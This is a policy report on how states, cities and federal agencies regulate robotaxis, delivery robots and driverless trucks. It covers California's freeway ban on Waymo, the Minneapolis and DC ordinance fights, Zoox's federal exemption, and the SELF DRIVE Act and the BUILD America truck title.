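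Needing approval from a legislature is a different kind of obstacle from waiting on a slow agency. An agency normally has criteria, and a company that meets them has a fair claim to a permit, but a legislature doesn't have to make a decision or give a reason. The people with the most to lose from the service, mainly drivers, also have more influence there than its future riders, many of whom don't yet know that they would use it. This opposition has less effect where companies can go ahead without a specific law, as in Minneapolis and Portland, where they were testing even though state bills had failed.

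### The Cruise precedent

Before the freeway restriction of November 2026, California had twice taken driverless cars off the road for safety reasons. The better-known case involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, days after the utilities commission let Cruise run paid service in San Francisco around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. It judged either step too drastic and instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

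On October 2, 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Within days Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in every other state, though none had ordered it to. It never regained its California driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

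The California Assembly Transportation Committee also describes the other case. In 2021, a driverless test car from Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign, and the DMV revoked the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which caused the software to register the car as out of position and shut itself down. Pony.ai regained permission to drive in late 2022, but with a safety driver.

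The April 2026 rules gave the DMV milder penalties. It can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area, road types, speeds or hours, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. The department had to negotiate roughly these terms with Cruise in 2023. A regulator with milder penalties can act earlier, because it doesn't have to be sure that a problem justifies shutting down a whole business.

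### The freeway restriction

Waymo had permission to use freeways long before it offered rides on them. By March 2025 at the latest, the DMV had approved its cars for freeways at any legal speed, day and night. Waymo told Paoletto that it had also been driving on California freeways for years. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Passengers could then travel 45 miles down US 101 from San Francisco to the San Jose airport, and Waymo extended its service to highways around Phoenix in the same week, according to Police1. The company made the change because it decided that its cars were ready, and no official approved it that month.

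On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides. In June it filed a software recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covering 3,871 vehicles. According to Potter, the recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars were returning to freeways by July 29.

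The DMV may have placed limits on Waymo in the spring too, although press accounts treat the May stop as the company's own decision. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes a later DMV statement that mentions "prior restrictions" following the May incidents.

The repair worked for about three months. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11 the DMV found an "imminent hazard" and imposed the freeway ban. The ban applied to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It became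 public on November 17, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

Waymo must supply evidence before it can return, but the DMV has set no timetable for reviewing it, and by early December Waymo had announced no return date. The company can still test with a specialist at the wheel, so it can collect that evidence on the roads where the failures happened.

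The order did not affect the rest of Waymo's business, which was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Cruise, by contrast, lost its entire service at once. The DMV acted five days after the second batch of freeway incidents. It would probably have taken longer if its only choice had been to shut down a service of Waymo's size.

Waymo also left the freeways of Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although Arizona, Florida and Texas had not ordered it to. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance there. It also had good legal reasons to leave. The same software drives its cars in all of these cities, so a lawyer for anyone injured in a Phoenix work zone the following week would have cited California's finding in court. Officials in the three states could also have issued their own orders. Whatever the motive, the strictest regulator's decision affected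 service in states with lighter regulation, as it had with Cruise. Waymo could still return to Phoenix's freeways at any time without asking the California DMV.

### What the permits check, and what they miss

Waymo passed every check before it was allowed on freeways. Its application was complete, its domain covered the roads in question, and it had driven many times the mileage that the new rules require. The fault with construction zones still reached the public because a permit approves a type of road without testing each situation that can arise on it. Approval for "freeways" covered both an empty stretch at noon and a lane closure at 2 a.m. with workers on foot. A narrower approval, such as one that excluded active work zones until the company had shown evidence about them, would have addressed the problem more directly. But it would also require the DMV to guess in advance which situations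 will be hard, and construction zones are easier to identify as a hard case now than they were in March 2025.

The July return may be the weaker step, because everyone knew about the fault by then and it recurred within about 14 weeks. The November conditions are stricter because Waymo has to satisfy the DMV before it resumes. Whether they work depends on what the department accepts as evidence. If, hypothetically, the old software entered a closed work zone once in every 200 encounters, it would still get through 100 in a row without an error about 61% of the time, so 100 clean encounters would prove little. It would take roughly 600 to reduce that chance to 5%. The same calculation works for any rate the DMV cares about.

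Much of what happened after deployment also went unreported for years. Under the 2018 rules, companies had to tell the DMV each time a test car gave up control to a human, but only until they moved to a deployment permit. The state's own reports therefore had the least information about the tens of millions of miles that Waymo drove with the public. The DMV learned about cars stuck in traffic from social media and news coverage. During the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

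Companies must now report every such immobilization, including how long it lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. They must also staff an emergency line that answers within 30 seconds. But they must report hard braking only for cars on testing permits, even though sudden stops matter at least as much once thousands of cars are carrying passengers.

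The April 2026 rules also cover the people who help the cars from a distance. Companies must train and certify these staff, who need a driver's license and must be able to immobilize a car. Remote operators must have held their license for three years and have no negligent-operator points on it. Remote staff can still work from abroad, because the DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts. There is also no legal limit on the hours of people who drive robotaxis remotely, although there is one for remote drivers of heavy vehicles, and an ordinary taxi driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

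Traffic enforcement has a similar gap. Since 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break the law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the manufacturer must give it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV's record of a robotaxi company's violations depends on the company forwarding its own notices. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses the license, but these notices carry no fixed penalty, and the legislative committee's staff could not tell what the DMV would do with them.

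## What cities can refuse, tax or delay

Cities have less power over driverless taxis than states do, but some can still keep them out, charge them or delay them. How much a city can do depends mainly on whether its state has barred local rules. Where a state has done so, the city still manages its streets and decides who may do business on land it owns, which often includes the airport.

### What a state bar takes away

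Under a Minnesota bill from March 2026, H.F. 3513, a company running cars with nobody inside would have needed authorization from the state transportation department and at least $1 million in liability coverage. Cities could not have added their own requirements or charged for licenses and permits (Burress, 2026, *Bill Summary H.F. 3513*). Similar bill text from the Minnesota House of Representatives would have barred local requirements "specific to the operation" of automated vehicles, so a rule that applies to every vehicle would presumably survive.

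| City power | Example | Under a bar like these |
|---|---|---|
| Rules aimed at driverless cars | A person must sit in every car | Lost |
| Licenses and fees | A city permit, or a charge per mile | Lost |
| Rules for all traffic | No stopping in a bus lane | Probably kept |
| Airport rules and fees | Pickup charges, waiting areas | Kept, if consistent with those for other vehicles |

Cities already hold the powers in the third row. In Minnesota, for example, Justia's *169.04 Local authority* (2005) records that cities could regulate parking on their streets and direct traffic with signals and police officers. A city can use these powers to decide where robotaxis stop and which streets close during a parade, but not to ban robotaxis.

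Airports, as landlords, keep more control. H.F. 3513 would have let them set fees and rules for driverless cars in line with those for other transportation services. The Reason Foundation's *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* supported the bill and called this approach nondiscrimination. An airport could charge a robotaxi what it charges a taxi and decide where it waits. Under that standard, an airport would find it hard to defend refusing robotaxis outright while admitting taxis, but it could probably still take months to agree on terms. An airport's consent is often the only local consent that a state law doesn't remove, as in Las Vegas.

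A city can also bargain, but only with a company that needs a contract or permit from it. Moe and Andrews, in *Make Room for Robots*, advise cities to attach conditions to any contract or permit they give a robot operator, such as incident reports, accessibility audits and disclosure of how many people assist the machines remotely.

### Minneapolis and St. Paul

In November 2025 Waymo began mapping Minneapolis with people behind the wheel, and it planned to offer driverless rides later. It wasn't clear whether those rides would be legal. Frank Douma, a transportation policy specialist, said in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Driverless taxis in Minneapolis* (2025) that Minnesota law was "silent, essentially".

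The legislature tried and failed to fill the gap in spring 2026. H.F. 3513 would have allowed driverless cars without giving cities a say. A rival bill would have created an advisory board and a state permit, and required a human operator while the state worked out its policy. It stalled in a House committee, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026).

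Cities objected to only part of H.F. 3513. Finn (2026), a lobbyist for the League of Minnesota Cities, wrote that the 842-member group supported a state framework with insurance and operating rules but asked legislators to remove or change the bill's ban on local rules. Huser (2026), writing for Minneapolis, argued that driverless services resemble taxis and ride-hailing and that cities need a similar level of authority over them. Huser described licenses and fees as a way to keep the use of city streets safe.

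With no state law in place, several Minneapolis council members wrote an ordinance that would have required autonomous vehicles to have a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, behind the wheel as a "human monitor", according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Companies would also have needed a city license. Supporters argued that the rule would protect the public and save thousands of rideshare jobs. Council member Jamal Osman added that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo goes to Silicon Valley.

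Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban". The economics support that description. Assuming a monitor costs $16 an hour and a car completes two rides an hour, the monitor adds $8 to each ride, and the company loses the main saving from automation. Waymo also pointed to people who can't drive themselves and to its safety record. Its cars had 304 fewer injury crashes and 35 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than average human drivers covering the same distance, according to company figures in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*. Those figures come from cities where Waymo already operates, so they don't show how its cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

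The Minneapolis City Council passed its driverless vehicle ordinance on October 1, 2026. Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On October 15 the council voted 7–5 to override the veto (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), two votes short of the nine required. Supporters promised to try again.

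MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that Frey's office had called the ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us". Ride-hailing gives that worry some support. Austin and Houston required fingerprint checks for Uber drivers in 2016, and Uber and Lyft stopped operating there until the Texas legislature overrode the rule, according to Route Fifty's *Drivers score win against Uber and Lyft in Minnesota* (2024). The Minneapolis ordinance would not have taken effect until October 2027. Its supporters saw the delay as time to study the issue, but it would also have given the legislature a whole session to cancel the rule before it took effect.

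It is less clear whether the ordinance could have survived under existing state law. In 2024 Minnesota barred cities from regulating ride-hailing companies on matters that state law covers (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *181C.10 Statewide Regulations*, 2024). A city may still refuse or revoke a company's license, but only for breaking the state's rules (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *181C.09 Revocation of License*, 2024). The bar on city regulation probably doesn't cover Waymo, because state law defines a ride-hailing company as one that connects riders to drivers, and a driver as an individual using a personal vehicle (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025). Waymo has no such drivers. Uber would be a harder case, because it would remain a ride-hailing company even if some cars in its app had no driver.

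State traffic law was the more serious threat. *169.022 Uniform Application* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) applies the state traffic code uniformly across Minnesota and lets cities adopt only traffic rules that don't conflict with it. The city could argue that its rule conflicts with nothing because the code doesn't mention driverless cars. Waymo could answer that the code already sets the conditions for operating a vehicle and that a city may not add another. But Waymo also needs the code's silence to mean that driverless cars are allowed, so it would be awkward to argue that the code fully governs them. The city probably had the better argument, though because of the veto no court had to decide.

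St. Paul took a slower route on October 14, when its council told the city's planning commission to study driverless vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections, according to MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026). Council president Rebecca Noecker said a human monitor might be the answer but it was too early to know. Council member Hwa Jeong Kim cited an estimate that rideshare drivers generate $561 million in economic output statewide. That number overstates what robotaxis could cost Minnesota, since they would replace only some of the drivers and would generate some output themselves.

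A study can't conflict with state law, so the legislature has nothing to override. But a study doesn't stop anyone, and residents have already seen Waymo's cars in St. Paul.

### Washington, D.C.

Unlike an ordinary city council, the council in Washington, DC, can change the law that requires a driver in every car. Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have allowed driverless cars at a price. After a 10-hour hearing in July, he published a revised version on November 10. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) compares the two versions.

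| Term | May version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Raising the fleet cap | Transportation department could do it | New law needed |

The November version limited each operator to 200 cars and the whole city to 800. An operator with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 up front, compared with $6 million under the May version. Alphabet could easily have paid the May price, but it could have kept out smaller competitors. The per-mile fee was modest in both versions, at 75 cents for a five-mile ride in May and about 38 cents in November.

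The cap would have limited operators more than the fees would have. Rogers estimated that charging, cleaning and maintenance might keep a third or more of the cars off the road at any time, leaving each operator roughly 130. Operators would have had to spread their cars across all eight of the city's wards. Nevada's cap for Tesla is 5,000. A cap as low as Allen's would limit the damage from a hidden fault, but it would also lengthen waits.

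Allen's terms would also have given rideshare drivers the right to organize, given transit half of the revenue left after administrative costs, and required a fifth of each fleet to be wheelchair-accessible by 2034.

The bill also set deadlines for the transportation department to decide on applications, and a company would have been approved automatically if the department missed one. A company would still have needed 90 days of testing and 75,000 driverless miles in the District before it could apply for commercial service, and Congress would have had 30 days to review the law. Rogers expected no paid rides before 2028 even if the council passed the bill in 2026.

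On November 12, the DC council's transportation committee voted down the autonomous vehicle bill, according to Bash (2026) in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The driver requirement therefore remains in place.

### San Diego and San Francisco

California has not given its cities a veto over robotaxis, so officials in San Diego and San Francisco have had to ask other governments to act.

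San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's application to the state, without success. Waymo began carrying the public there on September 1, 2026, according to ABC 10 News' *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). On September 14 the city council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide if and how driverless cars operate, Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported. Two council members had worked on the issue beforehand with transportation workers and labor leaders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). Emergency access was another concern, as news reports had described driverless taxis obstructing first responders, Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) noted. The resolution did not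 bind Waymo or the state, and the cars kept running.

On July 28, 2026, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie backed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill in Congress by Representative Kevin Mullin. Lurie had taken office promoting Waymo's growth as good for the city, but some residents had grown unhappy with the cars after July 4 traffic jams and a power outage, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026).

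Mullin's bill would require companies to give first responders standard emergency procedures and run a 24-hour hotline, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). It would also let officials draw a digital boundary around a fire or crime scene that driverless cars may not enter. Cities could then refuse the cars on a few blocks for a few hours, even though a city like San Francisco can't ban them.

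Waymo supported the bill and said minimum guidelines would give the industry and emergency crews a consistent framework. Officials said Waymo already carried out many of the measures, and San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said much the same about its practices there. A national rule would therefore require little change from Waymo, while its competitors might have to catch up. San Francisco would benefit mainly because cooperation would no longer depend on each company's goodwill.

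### Chicago's sidewalks

Cities often have the final say over delivery robots on sidewalks. Coco and Serve Robotics have tested theirs in Chicago under a pilot program covering 14 neighborhoods. In February 2026 the alderman (the elected council member) for one of those neighborhoods announced that he would block further expansion after hearing from residents. One council member could therefore stop sidewalk robots from spreading in a neighborhood, a power San Diego's whole council did not have over driverless cars.

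By mid-April, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the program, Moe and Andrews report. Over a quarter of them, more than 1,000 people, also submitted incident reports describing collisions, injuries, and robots blocking wheelchairs and strollers. We can't use this number to estimate how often the robots cause trouble, because people who sign such a petition are more likely to have had a bad experience, and we don't know how many deliveries the robots made. But the reports do identify who is harmed. Pedestrians can step aside for a robot, and often do, but someone in a wheelchair may have nowhere to go.

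Moe and Andrews make a reasonable case for delivery robots. They oppose starting from scratch with new "robot laws", and they list deliveries to homebound older people and lower congestion and emissions among the possible benefits. They point to Los Angeles, which set speed limits, weight caps, signage rules and data-sharing requirements for the robots, much as it does for scooters and street vendors. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson instead banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes.

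A city usually has more control over the sidewalk, where it already issues permits to food carts and cafés, than over the roadway, where state traffic law applies. It therefore tends to have more say over small sidewalk robots than over self-driving cars, even though a two-ton car is far more dangerous.

### Whether local objections found new risks

The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 is the clearest case of a risk that the state permits had not covered. According to Moe and Andrews, Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, and asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that staff could not keep up, and the cars froze where they were. Workers had to retrieve 64 of them by hand.

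Each car had followed the traffic code, and the state had designed its permits largely around individual cars. Nobody had asked how 1,000 cautious cars would affect a street network if they all needed help in the same hour. The engineer Philip Koopman called what happened an "operational management failure". Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University, have both argued for additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Emergency dispatchers and city officials dealt with the results first, and the state has since taken up some of their concerns in its questions to Waymo about San Diego and its new rule on emergency lines.

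San Francisco therefore exposed the problem without having a veto, but only after the cars had blocked its streets. In San Diego, the transit agency warned about stalled cars before the launch. By November there had been an incident at a trolley station, which local officials cited when they again called for local control, according to Murga. One incident doesn't prove that the agency was right about how often this would happen. The state partly addressed the danger in its April rules, which require companies to report cars that stall on rail tracks. But those reports come after a car has stalled, and the agency that runs the trolleys was probably best placed to identify worrying crossings beforehand.

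The objections in Minneapolis and St. Paul revealed less. Most concerned jobs, which a safety permit isn't meant to assess, whatever weight a council gives them. A human monitor in the driver's seat could have solved the emergency-access problem by moving a stalled car, but requiring the company to keep enough staff nearby to do so would also have solved it and cost far less. None of the council members MPR News quoted in either city mentioned ice, though Waymo's California approval excludes roads widely covered in it, and Waymo had test drivers in Minneapolis partly to find out how its cars handle winter.

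## National vehicle rules and driverless trucks

A company that fits a driving system to an ordinary car needs no approval from the national government before it carries passengers, but a company that removes the steering wheel does. Driverless trucks face a different national obstacle, a safety rule written on the assumption that someone in the cab can set out warning triangles. Together, two bills in Congress would remove both obstacles, and one of them would also take away much of the states' power over driverless vehicles.

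### Why a missing steering wheel matters

Waymo's cars keep their steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so they can meet the existing federal standards, none of which covers the software that drives them. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, can travel in either direction, and has four seats facing inward. It departs from parts of eight federal standards, which according to NHTSA cover defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. The wiper standard has little point in a Zoox because nobody needs a clear windshield to drive it, but crash protection still matters to every passenger.

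Whether a car needs national approval therefore depends on its equipment and hardly at all on how well it drives. A conventional car with a poor driving system can go on the road without federal permission, but a car with no brake pedal needs permission even if its driving system is excellent.

Zoox certified in 2022 that its vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it did, Just Auto reported. The agency ended the investigation in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met every standard. The exemption covered only listed vehicles and barred Zoox from charging for rides.

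### How Zoox got permission to charge

To run a paid service, Zoox needed a broader exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. The procedure has three steps:

1. The manufacturer applies on one of the grounds in the statute. Zoox's ground was that full compliance would stop it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.
2. NHTSA publishes the application and asks for comments. NHTSA (2026) took comments on Zoox's case, and on what conditions to attach, until April 10.
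3. NHTSA publishes its decision with reasons. It announced the grant on July 30, about ten months after its first notice of the application in September 2025. The exemption runs until July 31, 2028.

The legal test compares whole vehicles, so in principle a car can fall short on one standard if something else makes up for it.

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It can't sell them to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where the vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA can change these conditions as it sees how the vehicles behave, or withdraw the exemption. It will also issue "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the technology matures.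 This form of staged approval gives NHTSA a continuing influence over Zoox's service that it doesn't have over Waymo's.

The statute sets the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 Zoox vehicles a year, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), so the cap would restrict its plans. In January 2026, Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed raising the cap to 90,000.

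Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that Zoox's application contained "no data behind the promises". NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems outperform the equipment they replace, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving worked properly. The conditions on reporting and withdrawal partly address Kurdock's objection, though the evidence will come only after the cars are carrying paying passengers.

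That evidence will be hard to use without mileage figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained that most companies don't report how far their automated vehicles drive, so their crash rates can't be calculated. If 2,500 Zoox cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles, over which human drivers would cause roughly one or two deaths. Even a fleet at the cap would therefore take years to show whether its death rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so they would show a difference sooner if the mileage were known.

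Zoox is the only automated vehicle company with a commercial exemption. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warned that NHTSA's eventual rules may suit Zoox better than its rivals because the agency's oversight will develop alongside Zoox's technology. NHTSA has said its new standards will be neutral between technologies.

A vehicle without manual controls needs national approval as well as state approval, so national approval alone did not open any city. Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. In California, it still needed state approval before it could charge, InsideEVs noted.

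NHTSA may soon make such exemptions unnecessary. It has proposed changes to the standards on gear shifting, wipers, defrosting and brakes, including a rule that would let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and it plans to revise several others. It can also now apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. If the agency finishes revising the standards, a car without a steering wheel will no longer need an exemption, just as Waymo's cars don't now, and the agency will lose the leverage it used to attach conditions to Zoox's service.

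### The triangle rule

Trucks are subject to a second national regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which is also part of the Department of Transportation. It requires the driver of a truck that stops on a highway to put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway they go roughly 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck.

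A truck with nobody aboard can't set out warning triangles within ten minutes of stopping. Any breakdown on the highway could therefore put the operator in violation, even though the rule doesn't mention automation or forbid driverless trucks from moving. The operator could keep a person in the cab, which would lose most of the labor savings, or station crews along the route. A crew driving at 60 mph can cover ten miles in ten minutes, so each crew could serve about 20 miles of road, ten in each direction. The 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would need about 12 crews on duty whenever trucks were running. The triangle rule therefore worked much like a ban on driverless trucks, although nobody had decided to ban them.

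Waymo and Aurora, a company that develops driverless trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead of warning triangles placed on the road. The agency refused in December 2024, judging that the companies had not shown beacons would be as safe, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a renewable three-month waiver to use the beacons. A waiver lets the trucks run, but it is a weak basis for a national freight business because the agency can let it lapse.

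On a straight, flat road, a bright beacon on a tall cab probably warns drivers at least as early as a triangle on the ground. Just past a hill or a bend, the farthest triangle may come into view before the truck does. A car traveling at 65 mph covers 200 feet in about two seconds, and that extra warning could matter. On any road, the beacon can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along a highway to place it.

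### Where driverless trucks run

Driverless freight has developed mainly in Texas. Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's maker. Its competitor Kodiak started with trucks hauling sand on private roads in the West Texas oil fields. Both companies started before Texas had its authorization program, which now also covers freight.

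Deployment of driverless trucks was expanding quickly by August 2026, and states were writing the rules because there were no federal ones. The industry argues that the trucks will save lives and ease a driver shortage, while critics say they are dangerous and will eliminate jobs (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

California has resisted driverless trucks the most. It barred automated trucks of more than 10,000 pounds from public roads until April 2026, when new rules created a permit process. The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In August 2026, Teamsters California, a truckers' union, sued the DMV over the new rules. New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule applies to trucks too.

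A state's refusal matters more for trucks than for taxis, because a truck from Dallas to Atlanta must cross Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama, and any of the five states on the route can block it. If the 26 states that MultiState counted as open to full deployment were scattered at random, the chance that all five were open would be only about 3%. The odds are better on a real southern route because permissive states tend to be neighbors. Even so, the need for every state on a route to be open helps explain why Aurora started on a route inside one state.

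### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft in January 2026. These are the main clauses of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026):

- Safety case: a manufacturer must develop one before selling a vehicle with a Level 3, 4 or 5 system. It must describe the hardware, the software and the operational design domain, and explain how the system handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles, school buses and local traffic law.
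- Review: the manufacturer gives the safety case to the Department of Transportation only if the department asks for it.
- National standard: by September 30, 2027, the department must issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of a driving system. If it is late, it must explain why to Congress and set a new target date.
- Manual controls: a passenger must be able to order the vehicle to stop safely, and then get out. If so, NHTSA can't require controls that only a human driver would use.
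- Paid trials: the department may let companies carry passengers or freight commercially while they test vehicles that don't meet the standards. It can limit the number of vehicles, their mileage and their revenue.
- Data: manufacturers must report serious crashes to a national database, along with the miles their systems drive each quarter. The mileage reports would last at least five years.

The mileage clause would address the Insurance Institute's complaint. But under the draft, a safety case doesn't have to cover how the company monitors vehicles in service and learns from incidents. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones appeared only after its cars were in service, so these optional parts may be among the most useful.

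The preemption clause has the widest effect. A state or city could not prohibit a manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling a vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. States also could not require manufacturers to report crashes that the national database covers. They could enforce rules identical to the federal ones, and injured people could still sue under common law.

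How much this would remove is uncertain, because the clause restricts rules about selling and introducing vehicles but doesn't mention rules about driving them. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, expects the clause to override much of what states now do, but says they might keep rules for vehicles already in use, such as the power to revoke an operating license. The table applies that distinction to current rules.

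| State or local rule | Likely effect of the January draft |
|---|---|
| Washington, D.C.'s requirement for a driver in every car | Probably lost, but open to dispute |
| California's permit before deployment | Probably lost |
| California's order keeping Waymo off freeways | May survive as a rule on vehicles in use |
| State reports of serious crashes | Lost |
| State reports of stalled cars | Probably kept, since a stall is not a crash |

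D.C. could argue that its rule governs use, because it concerns who sits in a moving car. A company could answer that nobody would buy a driverless taxi that can't run without a driver, so the rule partly prohibits its sale. A court would have to choose between these readings.

On February 10, 2026, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved a revised version, H.R. 7390, in a 12–11 party-line vote. The committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) shows that the revision kept the safety case, the crash reporting and the removal of manual controls. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that it would still preempt state laws. Smart Cities Dive reported that Dingell withdrew as a sponsor and voted no, but predicted that the two parties would eventually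 agree on a bill.

### The truck title of the BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) is a five-year, $580 billion bill to fund highways, transit and rail. One part of it sets rules for automated commercial vehicles, which federal law defines as those of at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. It would not cover most robotaxis. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, and Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describe its main clauses:

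- Safety case: the Department of Transportation must issue a standard within two years. Manufacturers would certify, with a safety case, that the automated vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.
- People aboard: a human operator must be in the vehicle when it carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly children, as school buses do. A Level 3 truck must also have a fallback driver in its seat.
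- Remote staff: those who drive or assist the trucks must hold a commercial license and work in the United States. Time that remote and fallback drivers spend monitoring a truck counts as driving time under the limits on working hours.
- Warning devices: trucks may use beacons on the cab.
- Responsibility: the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck normally takes on the duties of a human driver.
- Advice: an 18-member committee that includes industry, labor and insurers recommends further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may handle.

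The beacon clause would replace a temporary waiver with a permanent right. The rules on remote staff's location and working hours are stricter than California's rules for robotaxis.

Sidley questions the requirement that school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous loads have a person aboard. If a safety case shows that the automated vehicle drives at least as safely as a human, keeping the human driver might make the trip more dangerous. But someone may still need to get children off a burning bus or tell firefighters what is in a leaking tank. The requirement makes more sense as a way to limit the harm from an accident than as a judgment about driving skill, although that purpose would call for a trained attendant more than a licensed driver.

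The truck title would affect state law far less than the SELF DRIVE Act would. A federal statute already lets the Department of Transportation set aside a state truck safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would make clear that this power covers automated trucks. A company could not sue under the statute to strike down a state rule, and would have to wait for FMCSA to hold a proceeding and decide against the state.

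FMCSA has seldom used this power. Its best-known use was in 2018, when it overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by deferring to the agency's reading of the statute, but courts no longer defer to agencies in that way. Peters and colleagues describe the bill as a shift away from the patchwork of state rules. The bill's text better supports Sidley's view that states would keep considerable leeway.

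| | SELF DRIVE Act (January draft) | BUILD America truck title |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Any motor vehicle with a Level 3, 4 or 5 system | Commercial trucks and buses with such a system |
| Test in the safety case | Meets "the needs for motor vehicle safety" | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle |
| Federal standard due | September 30, 2027 | Two years after enactment |
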